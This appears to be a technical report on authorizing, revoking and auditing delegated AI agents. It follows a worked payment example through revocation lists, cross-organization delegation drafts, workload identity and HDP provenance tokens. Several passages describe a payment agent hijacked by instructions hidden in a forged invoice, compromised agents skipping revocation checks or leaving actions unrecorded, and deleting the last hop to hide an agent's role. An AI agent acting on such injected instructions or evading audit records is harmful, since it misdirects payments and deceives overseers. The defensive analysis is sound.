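The delay can also exceed the refresh interval. If the company signs lists at 14:08 and 14:13 and the bank downloads the first one at 14:12, the bank may keep it until 14:17. Looker and colleagues recommend counting the interval from the download because this spreads the load on the server. For critical uses, they describe counting it from the time of signing, so the bank would download the next list at 14:13. The company can also give each list an expiry time, after which the bank must not rely on it.

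The issuer assigns a token's position in the list when it issues the token. The payment agent writes the executors' tokens offline, so they have no positions unless the company reserved some in advance. Dana can still cancel the whole task by marking the root token, because Asor's procedure checks the status of every token in the chain that has a position. Without reserved positions, though, she couldn't use the list to stop only the executor that is paying supplier C.

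If the bank instead queries the company's server before every payment, it can refuse payments from 14:10. But every payment then waits for a network call, and none can go through while the server is down. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that short lifetimes also add delay, since agents have to keep refreshing their tokens. It also considers a cryptographic accumulator, a compact value that can be used to prove a token's status. Looker and colleagues judge that accumulators still have scaling problems and lack a standard.

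Cancelling a parent token and everything derived from it determines which tokens should stop working, but the bank still has to be told. In Sweeney's individual draft (version -00, 28 July 2026, expiring on 29 January 2027), every action passes through the delegation server, so the server can enforce the cancellation itself. It must invalidate the token that Dana names within one second and all of that token's descendants within five.

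The server can do this only if it has a record of which tokens descend from which, and the token exchange standard doesn't require such a link. *ResidualAuth* (2026) contrasts that standard with HashiCorp's Vault, a system for managing credentials, where revoking a parent token normally revokes its children. Vault also allows "orphan" tokens, which have no parent and so aren't revoked this way.

If Dana's whole account were compromised, the company might want to revoke all her tokens and make her log in again. Parecki (2026) proposes a request that does this in *Global Token Revocation* (individual draft, version -06, 25 February 2026, expiring 29 August). Doing this over one forged invoice would needlessly end her other work.

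### Payments already on their way

Revoking authority, even instantly, may not stop a payment that the bank has already accepted. Suppose the executor for supplier C submitted its payment at 14:09:40 and the bank queued it for 14:15. By 14:11 the company has revoked the tokens and the executor has shut down. The bank still pays at 14:15 because it doesn't check the token again after queuing the payment.

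*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a "fence" at the service that performs the action. Once the fence is in place, the service rejects anything that depends on the cancelled grant, including work already scheduled. In the tests, a worker program had scheduled an action before the cancellation arrived. When the controller only sent a cancellation, the worker acknowledged it, but the action still went through in both runs. The action also went through when the controller retired the grant centrally without setting up a fence. With a fence, the service rejected the action in both runs, and again after a restart and when an out-of-date process tried it.

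All 17 test cases ended as Zhu and Wang expected. The actions were entries in a local file and involved no outside service, so the tests support the logic of the fence but don't show that a real bank could install one for each grant.

Their protocol reports that the grant can cause further effects, that it can't, or that this is unknown. A timeout never changes "unknown" to success. Dana's screen should also show only what has been confirmed. At 14:10 it can show that the company received her request. It can show that no more money will leave only after the bank has blocked the grant, and it should then list any payment that got through first.

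### Why offline checks delay cancellation

An offline check uses the request, the clock and whatever the bank has stored. At 14:10:30 all of these could be identical whether or not Dana had cancelled, so the bank needs a message to tell the two cases apart. If no message arrives, the bank can accept the request, which leaves a window for unwanted payments, or refuse it, which stops legitimate work whenever the connection fails.

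Better message formats don't remove this choice. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026; individual draft, version -01, July 2026, expiring on 28 January 2027) defines a signed statement that a particular authorization has ended. Anyone could deliver the statement to the bank, which could verify it offline. But if the bank hasn't received a statement, it can't conclude that none exists.

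*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing heartbeat scheme in which a parent agent must regularly prove that it is still running, or its children's credentials lapse. If the orchestrator sent a heartbeat every 30 seconds, shutting it down would stop the other agents soon afterwards. However, a compromised orchestrator could keep their credentials valid by continuing to send heartbeats.

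The harm also depends on how fast the agents work. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026), who works at Okta, multiplies an agent's call rate by its token's lifetime to get the number of unauthorized calls it can make, and compares this with a token that expires after a fixed number of uses. In a simulation with 100 calls per time step, a 60-step lifetime allowed 6,000 calls after revocation, immediate notification with a five-step network delay allowed 500, and a limit of 50 uses allowed 50. These results follow directly from the settings, so they illustrate the formulas but don't test them against real systems.

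A use limit still has the practical advantage that the bank can enforce it without hearing from the company. If each executor's token covers one numbered invoice, the two executors can make at most two more payments, however fast they run. But the bank has to keep the count for the whole grant, as with Dana's €5,000 budget. The limit also needs a deadline, or a slow agent could use its last permitted call days later.

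A deployment can use different methods for different actions, depending on their consequences. The agents could look up invoices using short-lived tokens and a cached list, since a few extra lookups after 14:10 would do little harm unless the invoices were confidential. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders are hard to undo, so it is worth querying the server immediately before each one and refusing the action if the server doesn't answer. The company might exempt small payments, but it should apply the threshold to the total since the last successful query. Otherwise an agent could make a hundred €50 payments without triggering a query.

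### A registry or a short life

*Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)* requires every token to include the address of a registry that records revocations (Haberkamp, 2026; individual draft, version -01, 2 July 2026, expiring on 3 January 2027). The draft's definitions require agents to check the registry before any action, but a later section lets them reuse an answer for the polling interval, which is five seconds by default. Under the draft, agents should check immediately before high-stakes actions such as large financial transactions. If the registry is unreachable, they must stop unless the token allows a grace period.

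With the default interval, Dana's agents would stop by about 14:10:05. But the agents do the polling, and a compromised payment agent could skip the check, so the bank should query the registry itself. IPP already requires this when agents from different organizations deal with each other.

The registry must also record which token every other token was derived from, so that revoking a token revokes all its descendants. But none of the draft's eight steps for deriving a token includes reporting the new token to the registry. If the payment agent created a token for an executor and didn't report it, the registry could not mark it as revoked. The bank could guard against this by checking the status of every token in the chain.

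In *HDP*, Dalugoda (2026) counts not needing a registry as an advantage of the Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) protocol, which also exists as an individual Internet-Draft (version -00). HDP relies on expiry and ties each token to one session, so the bank can check a token without a network connection. But the default lifetime is 24 hours, which is long for an agent that can make payments. Dalugoda recommends minutes where security matters more. Ending the session at 14:10 would help only if the bank were told, which requires the network message HDP was meant to avoid.

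For Dana's payments, a registry that the bank queries is the better choice, because a refused payment can be made later, while a wrong one may be unrecoverable. HDP's approach suits agents that work without a connection and can do little damage before their tokens expire.

### When an agent has two grants

The payment agent also works for Dana's colleague Marek, who has authorized payments to supplier B until 18:00. When Dana cancels, the agent loses the authority she granted but may still have Marek's.

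Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat grants and handovers as arrows in a graph that starts from trusted roots. An agent keeps its authority while at least one unbroken path from a root still leads to it. If e is the handover that someone withdraws and G is the whole graph, the agents that lose authority are

```
reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

where "reach" means every agent that a path from a root leads to. The graph has to describe one permission at a time. Marek's grant covers only supplier B, so it can't preserve the agent's authority to pay supplier A.

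The rule works well if Dana cancels because of a problem with her own invoices. Marek's payments continue, whereas a system that cancelled everything below Dana's handover would stop them without his knowledge. But she might instead cancel because the payment agent seems to have followed instructions hidden in the forged invoice. She would then see "cancelled" and assume the agent had stopped, when it could still pay supplier B up to €2,000 at a time under Marek's grant. She would want to stop the agent itself, which Liu, Yu and Jiang treat as a separate kind of revocation for cases such as a stolen key. The cancellation screen should offer both "withdraw my permission" and "stop this agent", and the second may need approval from someone with authority over Marek's work too.

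When several handovers are cancelled at once, their effects must be calculated together. If Dana and Marek both withdraw but each withdrawal is checked separately, each check treats the other person's path as still valid, so the agent wrongly keeps its authority. In random graphs, combining separate checks missed at least one agent that should have lost authority in about 21% of sampled cases.

For the main evaluation, Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from several others. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals:

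| Method | Withdrawals with the correct result | Shared agents preserved |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 1,960 (100%) | 320 of 320 |
| Cancelling everything below the handover | 35.7% | 0 of 320 |
| Cancelling only within one organization | 49.0% | not reported |

VERA scores perfectly by definition, because the evaluation uses VERA's own rule to decide which result is correct. How often the other methods differ from that rule is more informative, although the workflows were the researchers' own. The researchers also extracted 47 graphs from 28 applications by other developers, and 31 of the graphs contained an agent with several parents. Only 18 graphs could be used for the comparison, because the others contained loops. In those 18, cancelling everything below a handover gave a different result from VERA's rule for 54.9% of handovers.

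Checking the signed proof of who loses authority is fast. It took about 0.46 seconds for a graph of 2,000 agents, and a service does this once per revocation, not once per action. However, VERA doesn't send revocation notices to services. Liu, Yu and Jiang suggest allowing for some unauthorized actions, calculated as the agent's rate of action multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delivery delay. If a partner's server receives the cancellation after five minutes and issues two-minute tokens until then, the last token expires after seven minutes. At two payments a minute, that makes 14 payments. The rule also doesn't cover grants that need several approvals, such as two of three managers.

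A bank that checks complete token chains largely gets VERA's result without a graph, since Dana's chain fails and Marek's still passes. The graph matters more where a service only keeps a list of permitted agents. In both cases, Dana's unfinished work must not carry over to Marek's grant. Zhu and Wang allow work to continue under another grant only after a new authorization decision for exactly the same operation, with a signed receipt. The forged invoice should fail that test because Marek never approved it.

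### Tasks that outlast their tokens

Suppose instead that Dana doesn't cancel, and the work takes longer than expected. As long as her grant is valid, the agents can renew their tokens without asking her. The payment agent can replace an executor's expired token, and the orchestrator can request a new one from Sweeney's delegation server every 15 minutes. At each request, the server can check whether Dana has cancelled.

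The server should also check whether the task still needs the authority. Surapani and colleagues describe "authorization decay", in which a permission stops being justified while its token is still valid, for instance because the task is complete or the user has changed her instructions. If the agents have paid every approved invoice by 15:30, the server should refuse further renewals even though the grant runs until 17:00.

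Who can renew authority also matters. OAuth usually renews access with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. Sweeney cites another individual draft (version -04, July 2026) that gives agents delegated refresh tokens so that the agents can work while the user is offline. Sweeney's design keeps refresh tokens in the server's vault, where a compromised agent can't reach them, which is safer for payments.

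Renewal must not move Dana's deadline, add a payee or restart her budget. Any of these changes needs her new approval, which she can give on her phone through the second channel she used before. To avoid tiring her with prompts, the agents could send one request at 16:45 to extend the deadline for the two remaining invoices. It should list those invoices and show what the agents have already spent.

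The new grant should identify the old one, because the bank counts payments by the root token's identifier. If the agents have spent €3,600 and Dana issues the extension as an unrelated grant for €5,000, the bank starts counting from zero again and the total could reach €8,600. If the extension refers to the first grant and keeps its overall limit of €5,000, the bank can carry the spending forward and allow only the remaining €1,400.

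According to Dalugoda, a new HDP token replaces an old one by listing the old token's identifier as "parent_token_id", a field the new signature covers. An auditor can follow this link, but none of the seven verification steps checks whether a newer token exists, so the old one keeps working until it expires. HDP uses the same field when a second person adds approval to the first person's token, in which case both tokens must remain valid. A bank can't tell from the field alone whether to reject the old token or require it. In a clearer design, the new grant would state whether it replaces, extends or supplements the old one, and would include a hash of the old grant. The company should also revoke a replaced grant explicitly.

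If Dana removes supplier C and restarts the task at 14:30, she should sign a new grant instead of reactivating the cancelled one. Zhu and Wang never reactivate a cancelled grant. Status lists offer a "suspended" state, which would let her pause the agents while she examines the invoice, but lifting the suspension would also revive any unexpired token that still allows payments to supplier C.

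## Checking a chain from another organization

The bank could check Dana's chain because it already had her company's public key. Suppose the company now hires Halden, an outside firm that pays invoices for several hundred clients and can instruct the bank to move money from their accounts. Halden runs the payment agent and the executor. At 15:19 Dana's orchestrator starts a helper to send Halden supplier B's invoice, and four seconds later the helper asks Halden's payment agent to pay €1,800.

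Halden's verifier can check the signatures, hashes and limits in the helper's tokens, but these checks don't show that the root key belongs to Dana's employer. The root token names the employer as its issuer, and its signature is valid under the public key that arrived with it. An attacker could produce the same evidence by creating a key pair and entering the employer's name as the issuer.

Halden also can't be sure what the permissions mean. In the company's systems, "payments:write" might let an agent prepare a payment that a person releases later, while at Halden the same permission lets the agent release the money immediately. "Account-B" might refer to supplier B in the company's records and to an unrelated landlord in Halden's.

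The helper is another problem because it was created less than five seconds ago. Parecki (2026) explains in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* that OAuth was originally designed for developers to register each client with a server in advance. A later standard lets a client register itself on the spot by sending a name, a logo and contact details, but these give the server no basis for trust because a hostile program can send the same details.

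*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) uses a web address as the client's identifier instead, and the server fetches the client's details from that address. If the helper's identifier were an address at company.example, Halden would learn that whoever controls that domain had published the details, but not whether Dana had authorized anything.

### What a solution would have to do

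Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, sets out ten requirements for checking authority between organizations. It is an individual Internet-Draft (version -02, August 2026, expiring on 4 March 2027) that describes the problem and deliberately proposes no solution. Three existing arrangements each meet some of the requirements:

- In a bilateral agreement, the company and Halden exchange public keys and settle the meaning of each permission before any agent makes a request.
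- With a federated trust list, an organization that both firms trust checks its members' identities and publishes their keys. Each firm joins separately.
- In a public-key chain, such as Niyikiza's, each token contains the key for checking the next one.

| Reece's requirement | What meets it |
|---|---|
| R1. Every hop narrows the authority, and the verifier can confirm this from what it receives | A public-key chain |
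| R2. The verifier needs no agreement specific to this interaction | A trust list, if both firms are on it |
| R3. The verifier doesn't have to call the issuer during a request | All three, with stored keys |
| R4. The presenter proves control of a key | A public-key chain with holder keys |
| R5. No agent along the way can change the principal | A public-key chain, if the root token names her and the verifier uses only that name |
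| R6. The principal must herself be entitled to the action | None alone, though a bilateral agreement could give Halden signed data about Dana's permissions |
| R7. The verifier can check revocations offline and knows how old its information is | None alone, but a signed status list can be added |
| R8. Each party's records resist tampering and fit together | A public-key chain in part, because it documents the handovers |
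| R9. The method works with formats already in use | All three |
| R10. A person approves designated actions when they happen | None alone |

A bilateral agreement fails R2 by definition, and a public-key chain meets it only after the verifier has obtained the root key. Halden would probably do best to combine the two. It already has a contract with Dana's company, so exchanging keys too would take little extra work, and the chain then provides narrowing and proof of possession. R2 matters more for agents that deal with strangers, such as one that compares prices from 200 hotels.

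Reece divides R2 into obtaining a key and establishing whose key it is. Technology can solve the first part, for instance by publishing keys at a standard address. But a key from company-payments.example could belong to Dana's employer or to a fraudster who registered that name yesterday. Someone has to link the key to a real organization at least once, and that step can't be automated. The firms don't have to repeat it when the company replaces its key, because the company can sign the new key with the old one and Halden can follow that signed history.

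The evidence Halden needs at first contact can depend on what is at stake. If a company's agent wants to read Halden's price list, proof that the company controls its domain is probably enough. For payments, someone at Halden should confirm the key with the company through a channel that an attacker is unlikely to control. A trust list moves this work to the list's operator. This makes the operator an attractive target, because anyone who can replace the company's key on the list can write root grants in the company's name.

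R6 is difficult because Dana's permissions are in her employer's systems. Her employer could check them when she approves the task at 14:00, but if it moved her to another department at 15:00, Halden would still see a valid grant from someone who no longer had the right to pay suppliers. Checking only whether the payment agent may make payments would recreate the confused deputy problem.

Suppose the company wants a person to approve every payment over €1,500. Under R10, that rule must be part of the delegated authority, and agents further down the chain may tighten it but not remove it. A verifier that doesn't recognize the rule must refuse the payment. Dana's approval must cover the exact payee and amount, and Halden may rely on it only once. A refusal must not use up the approval. If Halden rejects the first attempt because its revocation list is too old, the helper can submit the same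 approval again after Halden fetches a new list.

Even this fails if the orchestrator also has Dana's password for Halden's website. As Reece notes, no record can then prove that the person who approved an action and the agent that carried it out were different parties.

### From one authorization server to another

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* takes a more centralized approach, with an authorization server in each organization. It combines token exchange inside the first organization with an existing standard for presenting a signed JWT to a server in the second. It is an OAuth working-group draft (version -17, 19 July 2026, expires 20 January 2027).

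1. The helper finds Halden's authorization server, either from information that Halden's payment service publishes or from a fixed list.

2. It sends its current token to the company's authorization server and names Halden's server as the destination.

3. The company's server applies its policy and returns a signed JWT called an authorization grant, addressed to Halden's server.

4. The helper presents the grant to Halden's server.

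5. Halden's server checks the audience and verifies the signature with the company's public key. It must refuse if it can't identify the subject. Otherwise it applies its own policy and issues an access token.

6. The helper uses the access token at Halden's payment service.

The third and fifth steps work only if the two servers already trust each other, usually because the organizations have exchanged keys. The protocol therefore still depends on a bilateral agreement or something similar.

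Modelled on the draft's sample, Dana's authorization grant would look like this once decoded:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "aud": "https://login.halden.example",
  "iat": 1796393940,
  "exp": 1796394000
}
```

It lasts 60 seconds and identifies Dana, her company's server and Halden's server. It contains no agent, scope or payment limit. The servers can add claims for these. The draft is meant to preserve the user's identity and what she authorized, but it doesn't define a format for this information. The two organizations have to agree on what each claim means themselves, so the draft doesn't solve the problem of "payments:write".

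Either server may also add, remove or change claims. Some changes are unavoidable because a user can have different identifiers in the two organizations. The draft's example user is "johndoe@a.example" in one and "doe.john@b.example" in the other. Translating identifiers makes R5 harder to meet. If Halden's server matched Dana to a similarly named employee of another client, every signature would still be valid.

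Servers can also omit claims to protect privacy. In another of the draft's examples, a financial institution tells a payment gateway a customer's transaction limit of $10,000 but not that she has a premium account. A badly configured server could instead send the account type without the limit. In Dana's case, Halden would then receive authority without her €2,000 ceiling and have no original token to compare with the grant.

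Under the draft, servers are supposed to check that the requested scopes are no broader than those of the original token. Halden can't confirm that the company's server did so, and it sees the path through the company's agents only if that server included it. The protocol therefore doesn't meet R1.

The authorization grant is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it could exchange it for an access token at Halden's server. Halden's server can reduce this risk by enforcing short lifetimes, single use and client authentication. Access tokens can be tied to a key that the holder controls. An appendix describes how this works if the company's server makes the whole request for the helper. The company's server checks that the helper controls a key and includes that key in the grant, and Halden's server copies the key into the access token.

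The draft advises Halden's server not to issue refresh tokens, because they could keep working after Dana logged out or lost her access at the company. Once the access token expires, the helper either reuses the original grant, if it is still valid and Halden allows reuse, or asks the company's server for a new one, which the company can refuse to issue.

The same protocol can carry the request from Halden to the bank, but Halden's server signs the grant the bank receives, so the bank has to trust Halden's account of what Dana's company authorized. A dishonest Halden could name Dana in a grant for a payment she never approved, whereas in a public-key chain the bank would still check the company's signature on the root token. Identity chaining therefore suits a single crossing between organizations that have a contract. With each further crossing, the final service depends on another organization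 to translate the claims honestly.

*Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal from June 2026, would add signed evidence of the delegation chain to a token exchange. It is intended mainly for services that share one identity provider, which Halden and Dana's company probably don't.

The chaining draft has almost finished the standards process. The IESG has approved it for publication as a Proposed Standard, and on 21 August it was in the RFC Editor's queue, waiting for its first editor. It had apparently not come out as an RFC by early December.

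### Knowing which software is calling

Workload identity gives a running program, or workload, its own credential. Typically, the platform that starts the program confirms what it is starting and issues a short-lived credential, so nobody has to copy a password into the program. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group works on these identities across several systems and organizations.

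With workload identity, the bank could verify that a request came from `spiffe://halden.example/payment-agent`. However, that agent pays invoices for several hundred clients and uses the same identifier for all of them, so the bank couldn't tell whether Dana or another client had authorized the payment. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, makes the general point that knowing which software is making a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. A service can also sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

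Even the identity of the software is ambiguous, because OAuth's client identifiers have never clearly distinguished a program from one running instance of it. Flanagan reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this problem at a joint session during IETF 127 in San Francisco.

Suppose the orchestrator starts 40 copies of the helper, and one reads a poisoned invoice. If all 40 share an identifier, Halden can't block the bad copy without blocking the others, and its logs won't show which copy requested which payment. If each copy has its own identifier, Halden receives requests from 40 clients it has never seen and may never see again. The best solution is probably for each credential to identify both the program and the instance, so that Halden can apply a standing policy to the program and still stop or investigate one copy. *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), an Internet-Draft from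 April, allows an agent identity to have several instances if a delegation links each one to the human who authorized the agent.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the main effort to combine workload identity with OAuth for agents. It describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The last individual version was -03, dated 6 July 2026. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The WIMSE group has since adopted the work as draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

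Kasselman and colleagues recommend practices based on existing standards and define no new protocol. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, the first version of their document, from March, required every agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier and called fixed API keys an antipattern. Both rules would help Halden recognize its callers, but the effect of the first rule on the 40 helpers depends on whether "agent" means the program or each copy of it.

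IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by some of the people behind AIMS, defends this approach by arguing that agents are workloads and that the field has "an assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. Reece disagrees, at least about requests between organizations, arguing that no widely deployed mechanism lets one organization verify a narrowed, multi-hop delegation from another without contacting the other organization.

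The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Inside Dana's company, workload identity, token exchange and transaction tokens already cover most of what the agents need. At Halden, these tools can identify the helper and carry Dana's name, but none of them lets Halden confirm for itself that each hop narrowed her authority. The proposals that make this check possible mostly use familiar components, such as signed JWTs and holder keys. They also need new rules for comparing one token with another, which two organizations must agree on before they can rely on them.

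The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same questions. In February, NIST asked in a concept paper, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), how organizations might identify agents and what metadata an agent's identity needs. On 27 October, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST blog series. The tenets are informal guidance that Halden doesn't have to follow, and they don't include a token format for it to implement.

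NIST expects many uses of agents to fit existing methods of delegating access. It wants organizations to give agents their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It considers this especially important where nobody should be able to deny a transaction later, as in payments and the sharing of health records. Because the binding can be to a system, it may not identify a person. An orchestrator bound only to the company's accounts software would fit NIST's description, but Halden would still not know that Dana had approved the task.

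### A helper that nobody registered

The *Workload Authorization Grant* draft addresses software that started seconds ago. It is an individual Internet-Draft (version -02, 2 November 2026, expiring on 6 May 2027). Carleton, Steele and colleagues (2026) work for Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity, but they describe the draft as exploratory, not as their employers' plan.

Suppose Dana's company runs its agents on a hosting platform that operates an identity provider. An administrator at Halden configures Halden's authorization server once to trust that provider. When the helper starts, the provider signs a JWT that identifies it by a unique string. The helper presents this JWT to Halden's server, which needs no earlier record of the helper and uses its own policy to decide what access to give. If the provider includes other claims, such as which customer the helper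 belongs to, the policy can use those too.

The platform never reassigns an identifier, so if Halden investigates a suspicious payment in March, the identifier in its log can't refer to a newer, unrelated agent.

However, the draft covers only workloads that act on their own behalf and excludes access on behalf of a user. Carleton and colleagues do intend the grant to work alongside delegation methods in which the workload is the actor. Halden could therefore accept the helper without any evidence about Dana. If Halden's policy let every agent from her company submit payments, a helper that had read a poisoned invoice could submit them with none of her limits.

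Halden needs both the workload credential and Dana's delegation chain, and it has to check that they belong together. Otherwise an attacker could combine a genuine credential for one agent with a genuine chain meant for another, much as in Chhaya's splicing attack. To link the two, the last token in the chain could contain the helper's workload identifier, or both credentials could name the same holder key.

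### Adopted drafts and individual submissions

An Internet-Draft can look more official than it is. SecureW2's headline attributed AIMS to "the IETF" when it was still an individual submission, months before any working group had adopted it. Flanagan (2026) warns in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a working group may discuss a proposal without accepting it as a standard. A group that adopts a draft has only agreed to work on it, and can still change or abandon it.

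The filename usually shows the difference. Names of adopted drafts begin with "draft-ietf-" followed by the group, while individual submissions normally have an author's surname in that position. In early December 2026, the main proposals stood as follows:

| Proposal | Latest version | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Token Status List | -21, 21 June | OAuth group, in the RFC Editor's queue |
| Identity and Authorization Chaining | -17, 19 July | OAuth group, in the RFC Editor's queue |
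| Transaction Tokens | -11, 30 July | OAuth group, planned for submission to the IESG in December |
| Client ID Metadata Document | -03, 2 November | OAuth group |
| AIMS | -03, 6 July, before adoption | WIMSE group |
| Workload Authorization Grant | -02, 2 November | Individual, five authors |
| Liu and colleagues' delegation records | -00, 6 June | Individual, four authors, expires 8 December |
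| Li and colleagues' delegated authorization | -03, 24 July | Individual, several authors |
| Niyikiza's attenuating tokens | -01, 15 June | One author, expires 17 December |
| Asor's attenuated delegation | -01, September | One author |
| Sweeney's delegation server | -00, 28 July | One author |
| Reece's requirements | -02, August | One author |
| McGuinness's continuation assertion | June | One author, expires 9 December |

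The adopted drafts cover identifying software, carrying a user's identity between servers and publishing revocations. Every format here that lets a verifier check for itself that each hop narrowed the authority is still an individual submission. Halden and Dana's company could use one of them now, but their contract should specify the exact version, because the rules can change between versions, as Asor's did for audiences.

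## Recording the path for later investigation

In January, an auditor at Dana's company questions the €1,800 payment to supplier B because the warehouse has no record of a delivery. The auditor wants to know who approved the payment, which agents handled it and what each agent was trying to do. The tokens expired weeks ago, so nobody needs to decide whether to allow the payment.

The executor's token proves that the payment agent gave the executor authority to pay supplier B exactly €1,800. It doesn't show why the payment agent picked that invoice or whether the executor ever used the token. A record of how the request arose can describe each of these steps, but it can't stop a payment. A company that wants protection and an explanation afterwards therefore needs both the tokens and the record.

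### What a provenance token contains

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol is a format for such records. Dalugoda (2026), in *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, describes it as an evidence trail and leaves enforcement to other software. The document is an individual Internet-Draft (version -01, 3 August 2026, expiring on 4 February 2027). Dana's token might look like this after the orchestrator's step, with the identifiers and signatures shortened:

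```json
{
  "hdp": "0.1",
  "header": {
    "token_id": "7b1e...",
    "issued_at": 1796389200000,
    "expires_at": 1796400000000,
    "session_id": "sess-5f0c...",
    "version": "0.1"
  },
  "principal": { "id": "dana", "id_type": "opaque" },
  "scope": {
    "intent": "Pay approved invoices from A, B and C, up to €2,000 each and €5,000 in total.",
    "authorized_tools": ["bank_pay"],
    "data_classification": "confidential",
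    "network_egress": true,
    "persistence": true,
    "max_hops": 3
  },
  "chain": [{
    "seq": 1,
    "agent_id": "orchestrator",
    "agent_type": "orchestrator",
    "timestamp": 1796389260000,
    "action_summary": "Send approved invoices to the payment agent.",
    "parent_hop": 0,
    "hop_signature": "Zk3v..."
  }],
  "signature": { "kid": "company-2026", "alg": "Ed25519", "value": "Qp81..." }
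}
```

The header ties the token to one session, and the scope describes what Dana authorized. The scope has no field for an amount, so her two limits appear only in the sentence under "intent". The "network_egress" and "persistence" fields record whether the agents may contact outside services and store data. Each entry in the chain includes a short description of what that agent intends to do.

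The issuer, here a service at Dana's company, creates the root signature while the chain is still empty. It covers the version, header, principal and scope. Each later signature covers the root signature, all earlier entries with their signatures, and the new entry:

```
hop 1:  [root signature, hop 1]
hop 2:  [root signature, signed hop 1, hop 2]
hop 3:  [root signature, signed hop 1, signed hop 2, hop 3]
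```

A verifier makes seven checks and stops at the first failure:

1. It recognizes the protocol version, and the header repeats it.
2. The token has not expired.
3. The root signature is valid once the verifier has removed the signature field and emptied the chain.
4. The entries have the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each refers back to the root or to an earlier entry.
5. Every entry has a valid signature.
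6. The chain is no longer than "max_hops".
7. The session identifier matches the verifier's own.

None of the checks compares an action with the scope. If the executor's entry read "pay supplier D €18,000", the token would still pass. Dalugoda recommends that agents refuse to add an entry that contradicts the stated intent, but each application's developers have to decide how to detect one.

The procedure also suits a live request better than an investigation. In January, the auditor's software would reject Dana's token at the second check because the token expired on the afternoon of the payment. The auditor has to run that check with the time of the payment instead of the current time. The company has to keep its old public keys because an audit may come a year later, and the draft has verifiers keep a retired key only until the tokens it signed have expired, which could take just a day.

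### Who can add an entry

In version 0.1, the issuer signs the root and every hop with the same key. The executor can't add its entry unless the company's service signs it. Only that service, or someone who has obtained its key, can extend the chain.

The signature on the third entry therefore shows that the service recorded a step and attributed it to the executor, but Dalugoda acknowledged in the March paper on the protocol that it doesn't show the executor took the step. The draft does not define how the service should confirm which agent is asking it to record a step. If the payment agent could submit an entry under the executor's name, the entry would look exactly like a genuine one. The company could also write a complete history in January with December timestamps, and every signature would be valid.

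This may not matter for an internal audit if the auditor trusts the team that runs the service. It matters much more if the company and an outside firm such as Halden disagree about what Halden's agent did, because the company signed every line of the evidence with its own key.

HDP's reliance on one key also means that only verification works offline, because an agent has to reach the issuer to add an entry. The company could avoid this by giving every agent a copy of the key, but then any agent could write a new root grant in Dana's name. A later version is meant to let each agent sign its own entries.

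### Removing the last entry

Suppose the finished chain has three entries, for the orchestrator, the payment agent and the executor. Someone deletes the second entry to hide the payment agent's part. The numbering jumps from 1 to 3, so the fourth check fails. Renumbering the executor's entry doesn't help, because its signature covers its number and the missing entry.

The checks do not detect deletion of the executor's entry, however. Two entries remain, numbered 1 and 2. The second signature covers only the root signature and these two entries, all of which are unchanged. The number of entries is below the maximum of three, and the session is the same. The token therefore passes all seven checks, and the auditor concludes that the path ended with the payment agent. Nobody needs to edit the token to achieve this, since a copy that the payment agent saved before the handover is identical to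 the shortened token.

Removing a hop invalidates the signatures that follow it, but no signatures follow the last hop, so the protocol can't detect that hop's removal. The March paper claimed that the protocol would detect the removal of any hop. The August draft corrects this and adds that a compromised agent can leave its actions unrecorded. With Niyikiza's tokens, holder keys stop the executor from paying with a shortened chain, but HDP tokens have no holder keys.

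Dalugoda suggests three remedies: a separate receipt that states the final number of hops, an acknowledgement from each recipient of the number it saw, or a "max_hops" value equal to the expected length. The last remedy doesn't work with the seven checks alone, because the sixth only rejects chains that are too long. The auditor's software would have to require exactly three entries. The draft mentions a signed length as a possible future feature, but this wouldn't reveal that the last entry had been deleted if each entry stated only the length of the chain so far, because the latest count would be deleted too.

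The August draft, version -01, also tells verifiers to empty the chain before checking the root signature. Version -00 left this step out, so software that followed it literally would presumably have rejected a genuine token as soon as an agent added an entry. Version -01 also requires verifiers to check the signature method and the references between entries, and recommends session identifiers that nobody can guess. The token format is still version 0.1, and the issuer still signs everything.

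### A handover with two signatures

The single key is least suitable when Halden runs the payment agent. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose records for this situation, in which each organization has its own key. The records are meant to let an investigator establish which organization released a particular output and whether the organization before it had approved the handover.

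For the first question, suppose Halden's payment agent replies, "Paid supplier B €1,800." The software that hosts the agent hashes the reply's exact bytes and signs a record containing the hash, using a key the agent never has. If someone later changes the reply to "€1,300", the hash no longer matches. The signature shows what Halden's system sent, but not whether the payment took place.

For the second question, Liu and Yu compare three ways to connect Halden's record with the company's:

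- In a signed linked list, Halden's record includes a hash of the company's record, and Halden signs the result.
- In a Merkle chain, Halden's record includes one hash computed from all the earlier records. This can let someone prove that a particular record belongs to the chain without showing the others. Halden alone signs.
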